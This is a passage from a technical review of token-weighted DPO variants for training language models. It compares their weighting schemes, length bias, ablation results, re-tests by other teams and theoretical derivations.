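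The bell curve is nearly the opposite of D²PO's decay. In a 300-token response, it gives a middle token about seven times the value of the first token, whereas D²PO at γ = 0.98 gives that middle token about a twentieth of the first token's weight. Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that language models neglect the middle of a text, citing research on how models use long contexts. That research is about text a model reads, so it doesn't show that the middle of an answer matters most to the answer's quality. Both methods beat plain DPO in their developers' own tests, so such results can't show which positions should get more weight.

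### Are TI-DPO's totals equal?

The answer depends on whether the bell curve's values also add up to 1, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes the weight as a combination of two distributions, which suggests that they do. In that case, every response has the same total weight of 1.

The formula as printed doesn't normalize the curve, whose values add up to about 0.6 T. A 300-token response would then have a total weight of about 54.5 and a 100-token response about 18.6, a ratio of 2.9. The gradient scores would contribute only 0.7 to each total, so the weights would come almost entirely from the bell curve and nearly all of the length signal would remain.

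### TI-DPO's own results

Yang, Lin and colleagues evaluated TI-DPO on the same six tests and three models as TIS-DPO: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. TI-DPO averaged 62.3, ahead of DPO at 57.7, TIS-DPO at 61.1 and the reinforcement learning method GRPO at 62.1. But the paper's results for the individual models average 62.0 for TI-DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, which removes TI-DPO's lead over GRPO. Three of TI-DPO's scores in the paper's summary are about 0.7 points higher than the individual results imply.

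The lead over DPO is much larger, and an ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggests that the weights contribute to it. Averaging the paper's six categories of ability gives these scores:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | 56.6 |
| No triplet loss | 58.3 |
| No bell curve | 58.5 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

The random-weight control shows that uneven weights alone don't help. But the paper doesn't report whether the random and uniform weights summed to the same total as TI-DPO's, so part of the gap could come from the overall scale of the weights.

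The effect was smaller in a separate test of λ. The GSM8K score was 79.8 with the bell curve alone (λ = 0), 81.0 at λ = 0.7 and 80.2 with gradients alone. The corresponding IFEval scores were 80.8, 81.9 and 81.0. Adding gradients to the fixed curve, which does not depend on the content, therefore raised both scores by about a point.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also prove that TI-DPO should reach a higher expected reward than DPO, but the proof assumes that unimportant tokens already have weights near zero. That assumption needs testing, because gradients may not identify the unimportant tokens. The paper also doesn't report answer lengths, and most of its tests would not reveal a change in wordiness.

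### A much weaker result elsewhere

Huang and colleagues retrained TI-DPO on UltraFeedback for the experiments in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. It barely improved on the untrained models:

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-SFT, untrained | 9.20 | 9.92 | 1,254 |
| DPO | 22.88 | 38.54 | 921 |
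| TI-DPO | 9.94 | 10.14 | 1,238 |
| Instruct, untrained | 33.60 | 37.57 | 580 |
| DPO | 49.02 | 53.98 | 533 |
| TI-DPO | 35.41 | 38.73 | 585 |

Over three rounds of evaluation, the base model averaged 8.33% with TI-DPO and 8.61% without it. Answer lengths also hardly changed. Training seems to have had little effect on the model, so these runs provide little evidence about how TI-DPO affects length.

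The settings may explain the poor results. Huang and colleagues tried two values of β and three learning rates, and kept the defaults for most other settings. They also found that the original code's combination of numerical precision formats worked much worse than the one they finally used.

Scale could be part of the problem. If each response's weights add up to 1, the chosen β of 0.01 leaves every margin close to zero. When Huang and colleagues made AttentionPO's weights add up to 1, they raised β to 2.0, 200 times the 0.01 used here. AdamW largely compensates for small gradients, so a small β wouldn't necessarily stop the model from learning. But very small gradients are more vulnerable to rounding errors, which would fit the sensitivity to precision. The triplet loss could also have interfered, because its strength relative to the main loss depends on the same scale. Runs without it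 at several larger values of β would help separate these explanations.

TI-DPO may also suit some tasks better than others. Huang and colleagues found that its answers were longer than DPO's but simpler and less comprehensive. Those weaknesses would hurt its scores more when a judge rates open-ended answers than on a test with definite answers.

### The cost of estimating weights

Most of the methods in this section cost more than AttentionPO's two extra passes per pair:

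| Method | Extra work | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, prompts | Score the data under two prompts | Generally unequal |
| TIS-DPO, trained pair | Train two more models, then score the data | Generally unequal |
| SePO | Train a small oracle, then score the data | Equal |
| TI-DPO | One extra backward pass per response | Equal only if the bell curve is normalized |

Yang, Lin and colleagues estimate that TI-DPO roughly doubles training time. SePO's oracle can be much smaller than the main model, and developers can reuse its scores to train several models on the same data. None of these methods slows down the finished model.

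### When the estimator has learned to prefer length

SePO uses plain DPO to train the oracle that scores tokens, but DPO is the method whose length bias the reweighting is meant to reduce. TIS-DPO has the same problem when its contrasting models are trained with DPO. If that training biases the estimator toward longer responses, the token weights can carry the bias into the final model.

This could happen with the token that ends a response. In the UltraFeedback pairs that Huang and colleagues used for their base model, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. A model trained on such data may learn to avoid stopping early. Suppose that, at the end of a short answer, the probability of stopping is 10% under TIS-DPO's good model and 30% under its bad model. A lower bound of −0.5 would clip the log-ratio from −1.1 to −0.5. The end token would then get a weight of 0.61 if the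 short answer was chosen and 1.65 if it was rejected, whereas plain DPO would use a weight of 1 in both cases. The main model would therefore learn not to stop there from a rejected answer 2.7 times as strongly as it would learn to stop there from a chosen one.

SePO's selection could have the same effect even though its totals are equal. An oracle biased against short answers gives their end tokens low scores. SePO would then drop the end token from a short chosen response but keep it in a short rejected one, and both would push the main model toward longer answers.

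Yang, Liu and colleagues expect end tokens to have the opposite effect. They argue that the oracle can give a low score to the end of an overlong or repetitive response, so that SePO discards it and doesn't train the model to write at that length. This is possible for chosen responses if the oracle can detect excess length. In rejected responses, however, SePO keeps the lowest-scoring tokens, so a low score makes it more likely to keep the end token.

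Their results don't show which account is right, because they report no answer lengths. The gap between raw and length-controlled win rates gives a rough indication of length, since longer answers tend to raise the raw rate. Relative to the length-controlled rate, SePO's raw rate was higher than DPO's on the two Llama2 models and lower on the other three, so these gaps don't consistently suggest that SePO's answers are longer or shorter than DPO's.

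Avoiding DPO wouldn't remove the problem completely. If TIS-DPO's contrasting models come from supervised training on chosen and rejected responses, they still learn that chosen responses tend to end later. Even a model that is only given opposite prompts may associate good answers with long ones. TI-DPO's gradients and ConfPO's confidence scores need no separate model trained on preferences, but the model supplying them may have learned to favor longer responses in earlier training.

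A useful experiment would be to train one oracle on ordinary pairs and another on pairs in which the longer response wins half the time, then compare their scores for end tokens. If the scores differed, training the main model once with each set of scores would show how much of the oracle's length preference passes to the main model.

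## Whether the discarded tokens carried information about quality

Most of these methods reduce the weight of some of a response's tokens. This does no harm if those tokens only made the response longer, but if they were the reason the judge preferred it, the model has to learn the preference from text that didn't cause it. Most tests of complete methods can't separate these cases because the methods change both the total weight and its allocation among tokens, but one experiment changes the two separately.

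### Changing the totals and the allocation separately

Li and colleagues ran an ablation of OTPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts. Four of the variants they list form a two-by-two test. Two variants keep the unequal totals of plain DPO, where each response's weights add up to its own length, and the other two set both totals to the shared length. Within each pair, one variant weights tokens uniformly and the other follows the transport plan.

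| Total weights | Allocation | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Uniform (DPO) | 48.14 | 51.52 | 2,168 |
| Unequal | Transport plan | 48.51 | 52.12 | 2,167 |
| Equal | Uniform | 52.60 | 46.36 | 1,796 |
| Equal | Transport plan (OTPO) | 53.37 | 47.58 | 1,791 |

The lengths are in characters, which is what AlpacaEval counts, at about 4.5 characters per token.

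Equal total weights account for most of the change. With uniform weights, they raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points and lowered the raw win rate by 5.2. With transport weights, they raised the first by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 4.5. They also shortened the average answer by about 370 characters, or roughly 80 tokens. Switching from uniform to transport weights added 0.4 to 0.8 points to the length-controlled win rate and 0.6 to 1.2 points to the raw one, and hardly changed the length.

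Uniform and transport weights produced answers of the same length, so their win rates can be compared without correcting for length. Transport weights scored slightly higher on both win rates each time, but each variant was trained only once. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on the same starting model, changing only the random seed moved Iterative SamPO's length-controlled win rate by up to 1.1 points, so the transport plan's advantage could be due to chance. Equal totals had a much larger effect, but whether it is an improvement depends on which win rate one trusts.

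Setting both totals to the shared length also takes weight away from the longer response, which acts partly like a smaller β, but two more variants suggest that this isn't why the answers became shorter. Using the transport plan, Li and colleagues set both totals to the average of the two lengths, and then to the longer length, which gives a pair more weight than DPO does. The answers averaged 1,791 and 1,808 characters, almost the same as with OTPO. The scale did affect the win rates. With both totals at the longer length, the raw win rate was only 44.77%, and the length-controlled win rate was also lower than OTPO's.

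It is less clear why equal totals shortened the answers, since the chosen response in this dataset was usually shorter and plain DPO still made answers longer. The chosen response was only 29 tokens shorter on average, but the gaps ranged from 4,058 tokens shorter to 2,218 tokens longer, so a few extreme pairs may have had a large influence. Training without those pairs would test this.

The variant with equal totals and uniform weights is also a control that SamPO's own experiments lacked. It gives every token of the longer response the weight that SamPO gives it on average, without drawing tokens at random. In the same setting, SamPO scored 52.17% with the length correction and 46.31% without it, and its answers averaged 1,806 characters. All three figures are very close to the variant's, so the randomness seems to have made no difference.

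LD-DPO had a higher raw win rate than SamPO. It scored 51.72% raw and 52.10% after the length correction, with answers of 2,036 characters. Its gain over DPO on the corrected win rate was about the same as SamPO's, and its raw win rate was no lower than DPO's. The excess tail may have held something the judge valued, which LD-DPO preserved by keeping part of the tail's weight. Alternatively, the judge may have favored LD-DPO's answers because they were 13% longer than SamPO's. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LD-DPO's answers were 9% shorter than DPO's and its raw win rate was 2.2 points lower, so LD-DPO doesn't consistently preserve the raw win rate.

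Human raters gave different results from the AlpacaEval judge. Averaged over the two experts in Li and colleagues' evaluation, the win rates against the untrained model were 48% for DPO, 47% for SamPO and 63% for OTPO. On this evidence, equalizing the totals did not help by itself, and the gain came entirely from the transport plan. But with only 50 questions per method, the gap between SamPO and OTPO is about two standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive.

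The clearest sign of harm is the drop in the 8B model's GSM8K score after training on UltraFeedback prompts. SamPO, LD-DPO and OTPO, which all reduce the weight of the longer response in each pair, scored three to five points below DPO, while SimPO matched it. With about 1,300 questions, a gap of more than three points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test required an exact match, so a change in how the model formats its answers could have lowered the score. The same three methods stayed within one point of DPO in the other three combinations of model and prompts.

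### Equal totals in AttentionPO

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* contains a similar test. AttentionPO normally makes the weights in each response add up to its length. In a length-normalized variant, they add up to 1, while the allocation stays the same. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
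|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| AttentionPO, length-normalized | 62.00 | 55.69 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

As in the OTPO ablation, equal totals raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the raw one. The losses were larger on the other two benchmarks. The MT-Bench score fell back to the untrained model's 6.78, and the Arena-Hard score lost about half of its gain over the untrained model's 37.57. When Huang and colleagues repeated their evaluation of ordinary AttentionPO three times, the margin of error was 0.7 points for the Arena-Hard average and 0.09 for the MT-Bench average, so neither drop is likely to be evaluation noise. However, neither benchmark corrects for length, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths for this variant. If its answers were shorter, some of the drop may come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

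The variant also used a β of 2.0 instead of 0.005, which is 400 times larger. It divides the token weights by the response length, so the two changes cancel out for a 400-token response. Because responses in this dataset average about 360 tokens, a typical pair trains the model about as strongly as before.

But the balance between short and long pairs changes a great deal. For the same token log-ratios, a pair of 40-token responses has ten times its previous margin, and a pair of 800-token responses has half. OTPO avoids this by setting the totals to the shared length, so longer pairs still get more weight. The harm in AttentionPO's variant may come from its heavy emphasis on short answers rather than from equal totals within a pair. Huang and colleagues also chose β for ordinary AttentionPO from four values but mention only one for the variant.

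They speculate that normalization changes the goal of training. Ordinary AttentionPO maximizes the total reward of an answer, they argue, while the normalized variant maximizes the average reward per token. If a 100-token answer earns 10 units of reward and a 300-token answer earns 15, the total favors the longer answer, but the average favors the shorter one, at 0.1 per token against 0.05. A model trained on averages would leave out useful text whenever that text earned less reward per token than the rest of the answer.

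The formula also allows another interpretation. DPO's derivation starts from a reward for the whole response and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Dividing only the penalty by the response's length gives the same loss as the variant, while the reward still applies to the whole response. Training would still favor the best complete answer, but long answers could drift further from the reference model for the same penalty. The preference labels fit this interpretation better because they compare complete responses.

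SimPO's results also complicate the explanation. SimPO averages over tokens too, yet it scored 54.94% on Arena-Hard in the same evaluation, higher than ordinary AttentionPO. The explanation could still hold for MT-Bench, where SimPO scored 6.51, lower than the untrained model.

### The same methods in other teams' tests

Developers usually test a new method against older ones, which gives some independent evidence about the older methods. The table shows how much each method improved on DPO's length-controlled win rate, averaged over all model and data combinations in each paper, with the number of combinations in brackets.

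| Method | Tested by its developers | Tested by others |
|---|---|---|
| SamPO | +5.7 (2) | +1.2 (6) in Liu and colleagues; +0.2 (6) in Li and colleagues |
| LD-DPO | +3.6 (6) | +1.1 (6) in Li and colleagues |
| OTPO | +2.4 (6) | +1.9 (2) in Huang and colleagues |

SamPO's gain over DPO shrank the most. The three older papers all trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, and SamPO beat DPO by 8.8 points in its own paper, 0.6 in the LD-DPO paper (40.77% against 40.21%) and 4.0 in the OTPO paper. When the prompts came from HelpSteer2, SamPO scored 1.0 point below DPO on the same model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 1.9 points below DPO with UltraFeedback and 1.4 below with HelpSteer2.

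The other benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' tests don't settle the question either. SamPO scored slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, averaging 21.2% against 20.4% over three models, but lower on MT-Bench for four of six models. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 3.55 on MT-Bench's ten math questions, compared with 5.30 for DPO. That gap isn't alarming, because the same SamPO model did better than DPO on GSM8K, by 83.8% to 82.7%.

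Unequal tuning may explain part of the shrinkage. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but only one setting for SamPO. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and β by testing plain DPO, then used the same values for every method except SimPO. This favors DPO, because the values were chosen for its loss. Methods that set the totals to the shared length have smaller margins, so their best β may be different. In the SamPO paper, by contrast, DPO ran at β = 0.1 and barely changed Llama3-8B-Instruct, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

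Li and colleagues' test of LD-DPO also bears on the earlier question of whether α should apply to the reference model. In their loss it does, and LD-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in three of their six settings and longer in the other three. In the original experiments, LD-DPO shortened answers on all six models, by 8% to 39%. This difference is what one would expect if the original code didn't apply α to the reference model and so contained a hidden length penalty. But the two papers also differ in their training data and partly in β, so this isn't proof.

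The most recent of these re-tests, by Huang and colleagues (2026), covers OTPO and TI-DPO but not SamPO or LD-DPO. The table shows averages over three rounds of evaluation.

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-SFT, DPO | 21.9 | 17.0 | 38.3 |
| Base-SFT, R-DPO | 22.2 | 15.9 | 28.1 |
| Base-SFT, OTPO | 22.4 | 13.6 | 45.6 |
| Instruct, DPO | 49.0 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
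| Instruct, R-DPO | 50.5 | 45.6 | 54.2 |
| Instruct, OTPO | 52.3 | 45.0 | 52.5 |

OTPO's advantage on the length-controlled win rate persisted on the Instruct model but nearly disappeared on the base model, where OTPO ran with settings chosen for the Instruct model. On Arena-Hard, OTPO did much better than DPO on the base model and somewhat worse on the Instruct model. R-DPO, which gives every token its full weight and handles length through a separate term, came within two points of OTPO on the length-controlled win rate for both models. Some of the benefit may therefore be achievable without discarding any tokens.

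### Scores that depend on the other response

In plain DPO, the implicit reward of a response depends only on the prompt and the response. In SamPO, LD-DPO and OTPO, it also depends on the other response in the pair. SamPO and LD-DPO set a response's token weights according to the other response's length, and OTPO also uses the other response's content. For example, if a 300-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token and β = 0.1, SamPO gives it an average implicit reward of 0.2 when the other response has 100 tokens and 0.6 when the other response has 300.

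This means a single reward function may not fit all the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A has 100 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.03, B has 300 tokens at 0.02, and C has 300 tokens at 0.01. SamPO's expected margin is 0.1 for A over B and 0.3 for B over C. If each answer had its own reward, the margin of A over C would be the sum of these, 0.4, but SamPO makes it 0.2. The ranking is still consistent, because SamPO's expected margin always favors the answer with the higher average log-ratio.

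LD-DPO can produce rankings that go round in a circle. The next table gives the summed log-ratios for each block of 100 tokens in three other answers:

| Answer | Tokens 1–100 | Tokens 101–200 | Tokens 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | | |
| B | 1 | 4 | |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With α = 0, each comparison counts only the tokens within the shared length. A beats B by 2 to 1 over the first 100 tokens, B beats C by 5 to 4 over the first 200, and C beats A by 3 to 2 over the first 100. No set of rewards for A, B and C could produce this cycle. Other numbers give similar cycles for any α below 1.

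Such a contradiction never shows up in the usual training data, because each UltraFeedback prompt contributes one pair and the model never trains on the same response with two different partners. The loss remains well defined, and training can still improve the model. But DPO's derivation, which shows that the trained model is the best trade-off between a reward and a penalty, no longer applies when a response doesn't have a reward of its own. A developer also can't use the trained model's implicit reward to score a new response by itself, because the token weights depend on a partner, and a single response has none.

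Human preferences may not fit a single reward function. A 300-token answer might seem thorough next to one that answers only half the question, but padded next to one that covers everything in 100 tokens. A score that depends on the other answer in the pair could capture this, but SamPO and LD-DPO adjust token weights only for the other answer's length, not for whether it covers the same content.

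SimPO, D²PO, TIS-DPO and SePO don't have this problem, because they compute the weights for each response without using the other one. AttentionPO does, because the prompt that produces its attention weights includes both responses. A token's weight can therefore change when its response is paired with a different one, even though the weights always sum to the response's length.

### The objective behind AttentionPO

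Huang and colleagues try to give token weighting the kind of foundation that plain DPO has. They start from a reinforcement learning objective in which each token's log-ratio q counts toward the penalty in proportion to its weight w. The model should maximize the average, over the responses it writes, of

r(x, y) − β · Σₜ wₜ qₜ

If every weight is 1, the average of the sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, and this is the objective behind plain DPO. For unequal weights, they proceed as follows:

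1. Define a weighted probability π̃ by multiplying each token's log-probability by its weight and adding up the results. Do the same for the reference model to get π̃₀.
2. Apply DPO's solution to these weighted probabilities, so that π̃(y | x) = π̃₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).
3. Solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β Σₜ wₜ qₜ + β log Z(x).
4. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, so that Z cancels and only the weighted margin remains.

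The second step is only approximate. In DPO's original proof, the expression to minimize is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and its ideal form, which is smallest when the two are the same. Here the responses come from the model's ordinary probabilities π, while the expression contains the weighted ones, so it is no longer a true divergence and its minimum may lie elsewhere. Rescaling π̃ so that it adds up to 1 doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues therefore call their solution "near-optimal" and prove a bound on its distance from the real optimum:

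distance ≤ √(δC / 2) · [ √(L₁ + L₂) + √(L₁ + L₃) ]

δ is the largest difference between any token weight and 1, and C is the largest absolute value of any token log-ratio. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average answer lengths of the ideal DPO model, the true optimum and the approximate solution. The distance measures how much two models' distributions over answers differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound shrinks to zero as the weights approach 1, but it is far too loose for AttentionPO's actual weights. With average answers of 350 tokens and log-ratios no larger than 0.1, it drops below 1 only if every weight is within about 0.7% of 1. AttentionPO's heaviest token can count more than 30 times as much as in plain DPO, which makes the bound much greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

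Weights that depend on the partner also cause a problem for the derivation. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so each token of each response needs a weight that stays the same from pair to pair. Otherwise, the chosen and rejected responses can have different values of Z, which don't cancel.

Under this objective, a higher weight on a token increases the penalty for changing its probability, so the ideal model stays closer to the reference on the tokens that matter most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but they argue that important tokens dominate the reward, which gives the model the strongest incentive to over-optimize them. During training, a heavily weighted token gets a larger gradient at first, but it needs a smaller change to produce the same margin, so its updates fade sooner. The benchmark results don't isolate this effect, so they don't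 show whether it prevents over-optimization or limits useful learning on important tokens.

### Length as a shortcut and length as substance

The strongest case for discarding tokens treats length as a shortcut. When the longer response is usually preferred, a model can reduce its loss by writing more, without learning what made the better answers better. It can then write too much when a prompt calls for one sentence. Length is easy to learn because every decision about whether to stop affects it, whereas the reasons one answer is better differ from prompt to prompt. On this view, the extra tokens in the longer response teach the model to write more even when they are good, and ignoring some of them will push the model to learn from differences in content.

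Several findings fit this view. In the OTPO ablation, equal totals shortened the 8B model's answers by 17% and raised the length-controlled win rate. LD-DPO matched DPO on two of three models on Arena-Hard with shorter answers, even though that benchmark's judge tends to reward length. Li and colleagues' plot of margins against the difference in length between the two responses fits poorly. DPO's margins stayed close to 0.1 whatever the difference was, but they should have varied with it if length were driving them. OTPO's margins ranged from −0.4 to 1.0, with the largest in pairs of similar length.

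The opposing view is that people and judge models often prefer the longer response because of what the extra text contains. For example, two responses might give the same steps for resetting a router, and one might be preferred only because it goes on to warn that a reset erases the Wi-Fi password. LD-DPO with α = 0 removes the warning from the comparison, and SamPO keeps only a random part of it, but the preference label stays the same. If the remaining text is identical in both responses, the gradients cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the wording differs slightly, the pair becomes misleading, because the model learns to prefer one phrasing of the same steps over another.

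Liu and colleagues found that α = 0 wasn't the best setting, and they take this as a sign that longer responses convey genuine preferences. Two other results also suggest this. AttentionPO's scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard dropped after length normalization, and LD-DPO kept its raw win rate on the 8B model while the methods with equal totals lost about five points. Each of these results has another possible explanation, such as a change in scale or a judge biased toward long answers.

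Both views can be right, each about different pairs. The extra text at the end of the longer response might be repetition in one pair and a proof step missing from the shorter response in another, and methods based on length or position treat the two alike. Weights based on content could in principle distinguish them, but OTPO's transport plan gives less weight to text with no counterpart in the other response, such as a warning that only one response contains. AttentionPO might give that warning more weight if the judge attends to it, but its weights have the interpretation problems described earlier.

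A shorter answer isn't always more accurate. Lu and colleagues show two models' answers when asked what year the battleship Yamato was built. The DPO model first denies that a ship of that name existed, then describes it at length. The SamPO model's answer is better overall because it is shorter and doesn't contradict itself. But it says the ship was launched in December 1941, when the launch was in August 1940, and the DPO model gives the correct year. A judge that compares only fluency and length could miss both the false denial and the wrong date.

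### What a length-controlled win rate can decide

The length-controlled win rate can't show which of the two views is right when answers differ in length. AlpacaEval's regression estimates how the judge's verdicts vary with the length difference and removes that part of the result. This removes a bias if the judge favors long answers merely for their length, but it also removes a real quality advantage if longer answers win because they contain more useful information. Both cases produce the same statistical relationship between length and winning, so the regression can't distinguish them.

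R-DPO provides a good illustration. Li and colleagues trained it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HelpSteer2 prompts:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 |
| DPO | 27.91 | 27.45 | 1,945 |
| R-DPO | 28.23 | 22.53 | 1,654 |

The results are equally compatible with treating length as a shortcut or as substance. Someone who considers it a shortcut would say that R-DPO improved the model as much as DPO did and also made it more concise. The opposing view would point out that R-DPO's answers won no more often than the untrained model's, and might add that a reader who doesn't mind long answers gained nothing from the training.

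The correction has some outside support. Across many models, it brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. This suggests that the judge favors long answers more than the voters do. But a better ranking of very different models doesn't show that the correction is accurate to within a few points for two versions of the same model. The voters may also be biased toward long answers.

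The metric is more informative when length has little or no effect on the comparison. If two models write equally long answers, as the models trained with uniform and transport weights do, both win rates measure much the same thing. If a method raises both win rates and shortens the answers, extra length can't explain the improvement. Lu and colleagues' results for SamPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct fit this pattern, although later tests found much smaller gains. A method that lowers both win rates without shortening the answers has probably made the model worse.

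A more direct test would hold Li and colleagues' DPO model and OTPO to the same length, about 1,800 characters per answer, and have judges compare the answers. If the two did equally well, equalizing the totals would have changed little besides length, and a user could get the same result by asking for shorter answers. If OTPO still won, its training would have improved the content. Researchers could also test what the discarded tokens contributed by building training pairs in which the excess tail is known to be either padding or the reason for the preference, and comparing the methods on each kind.
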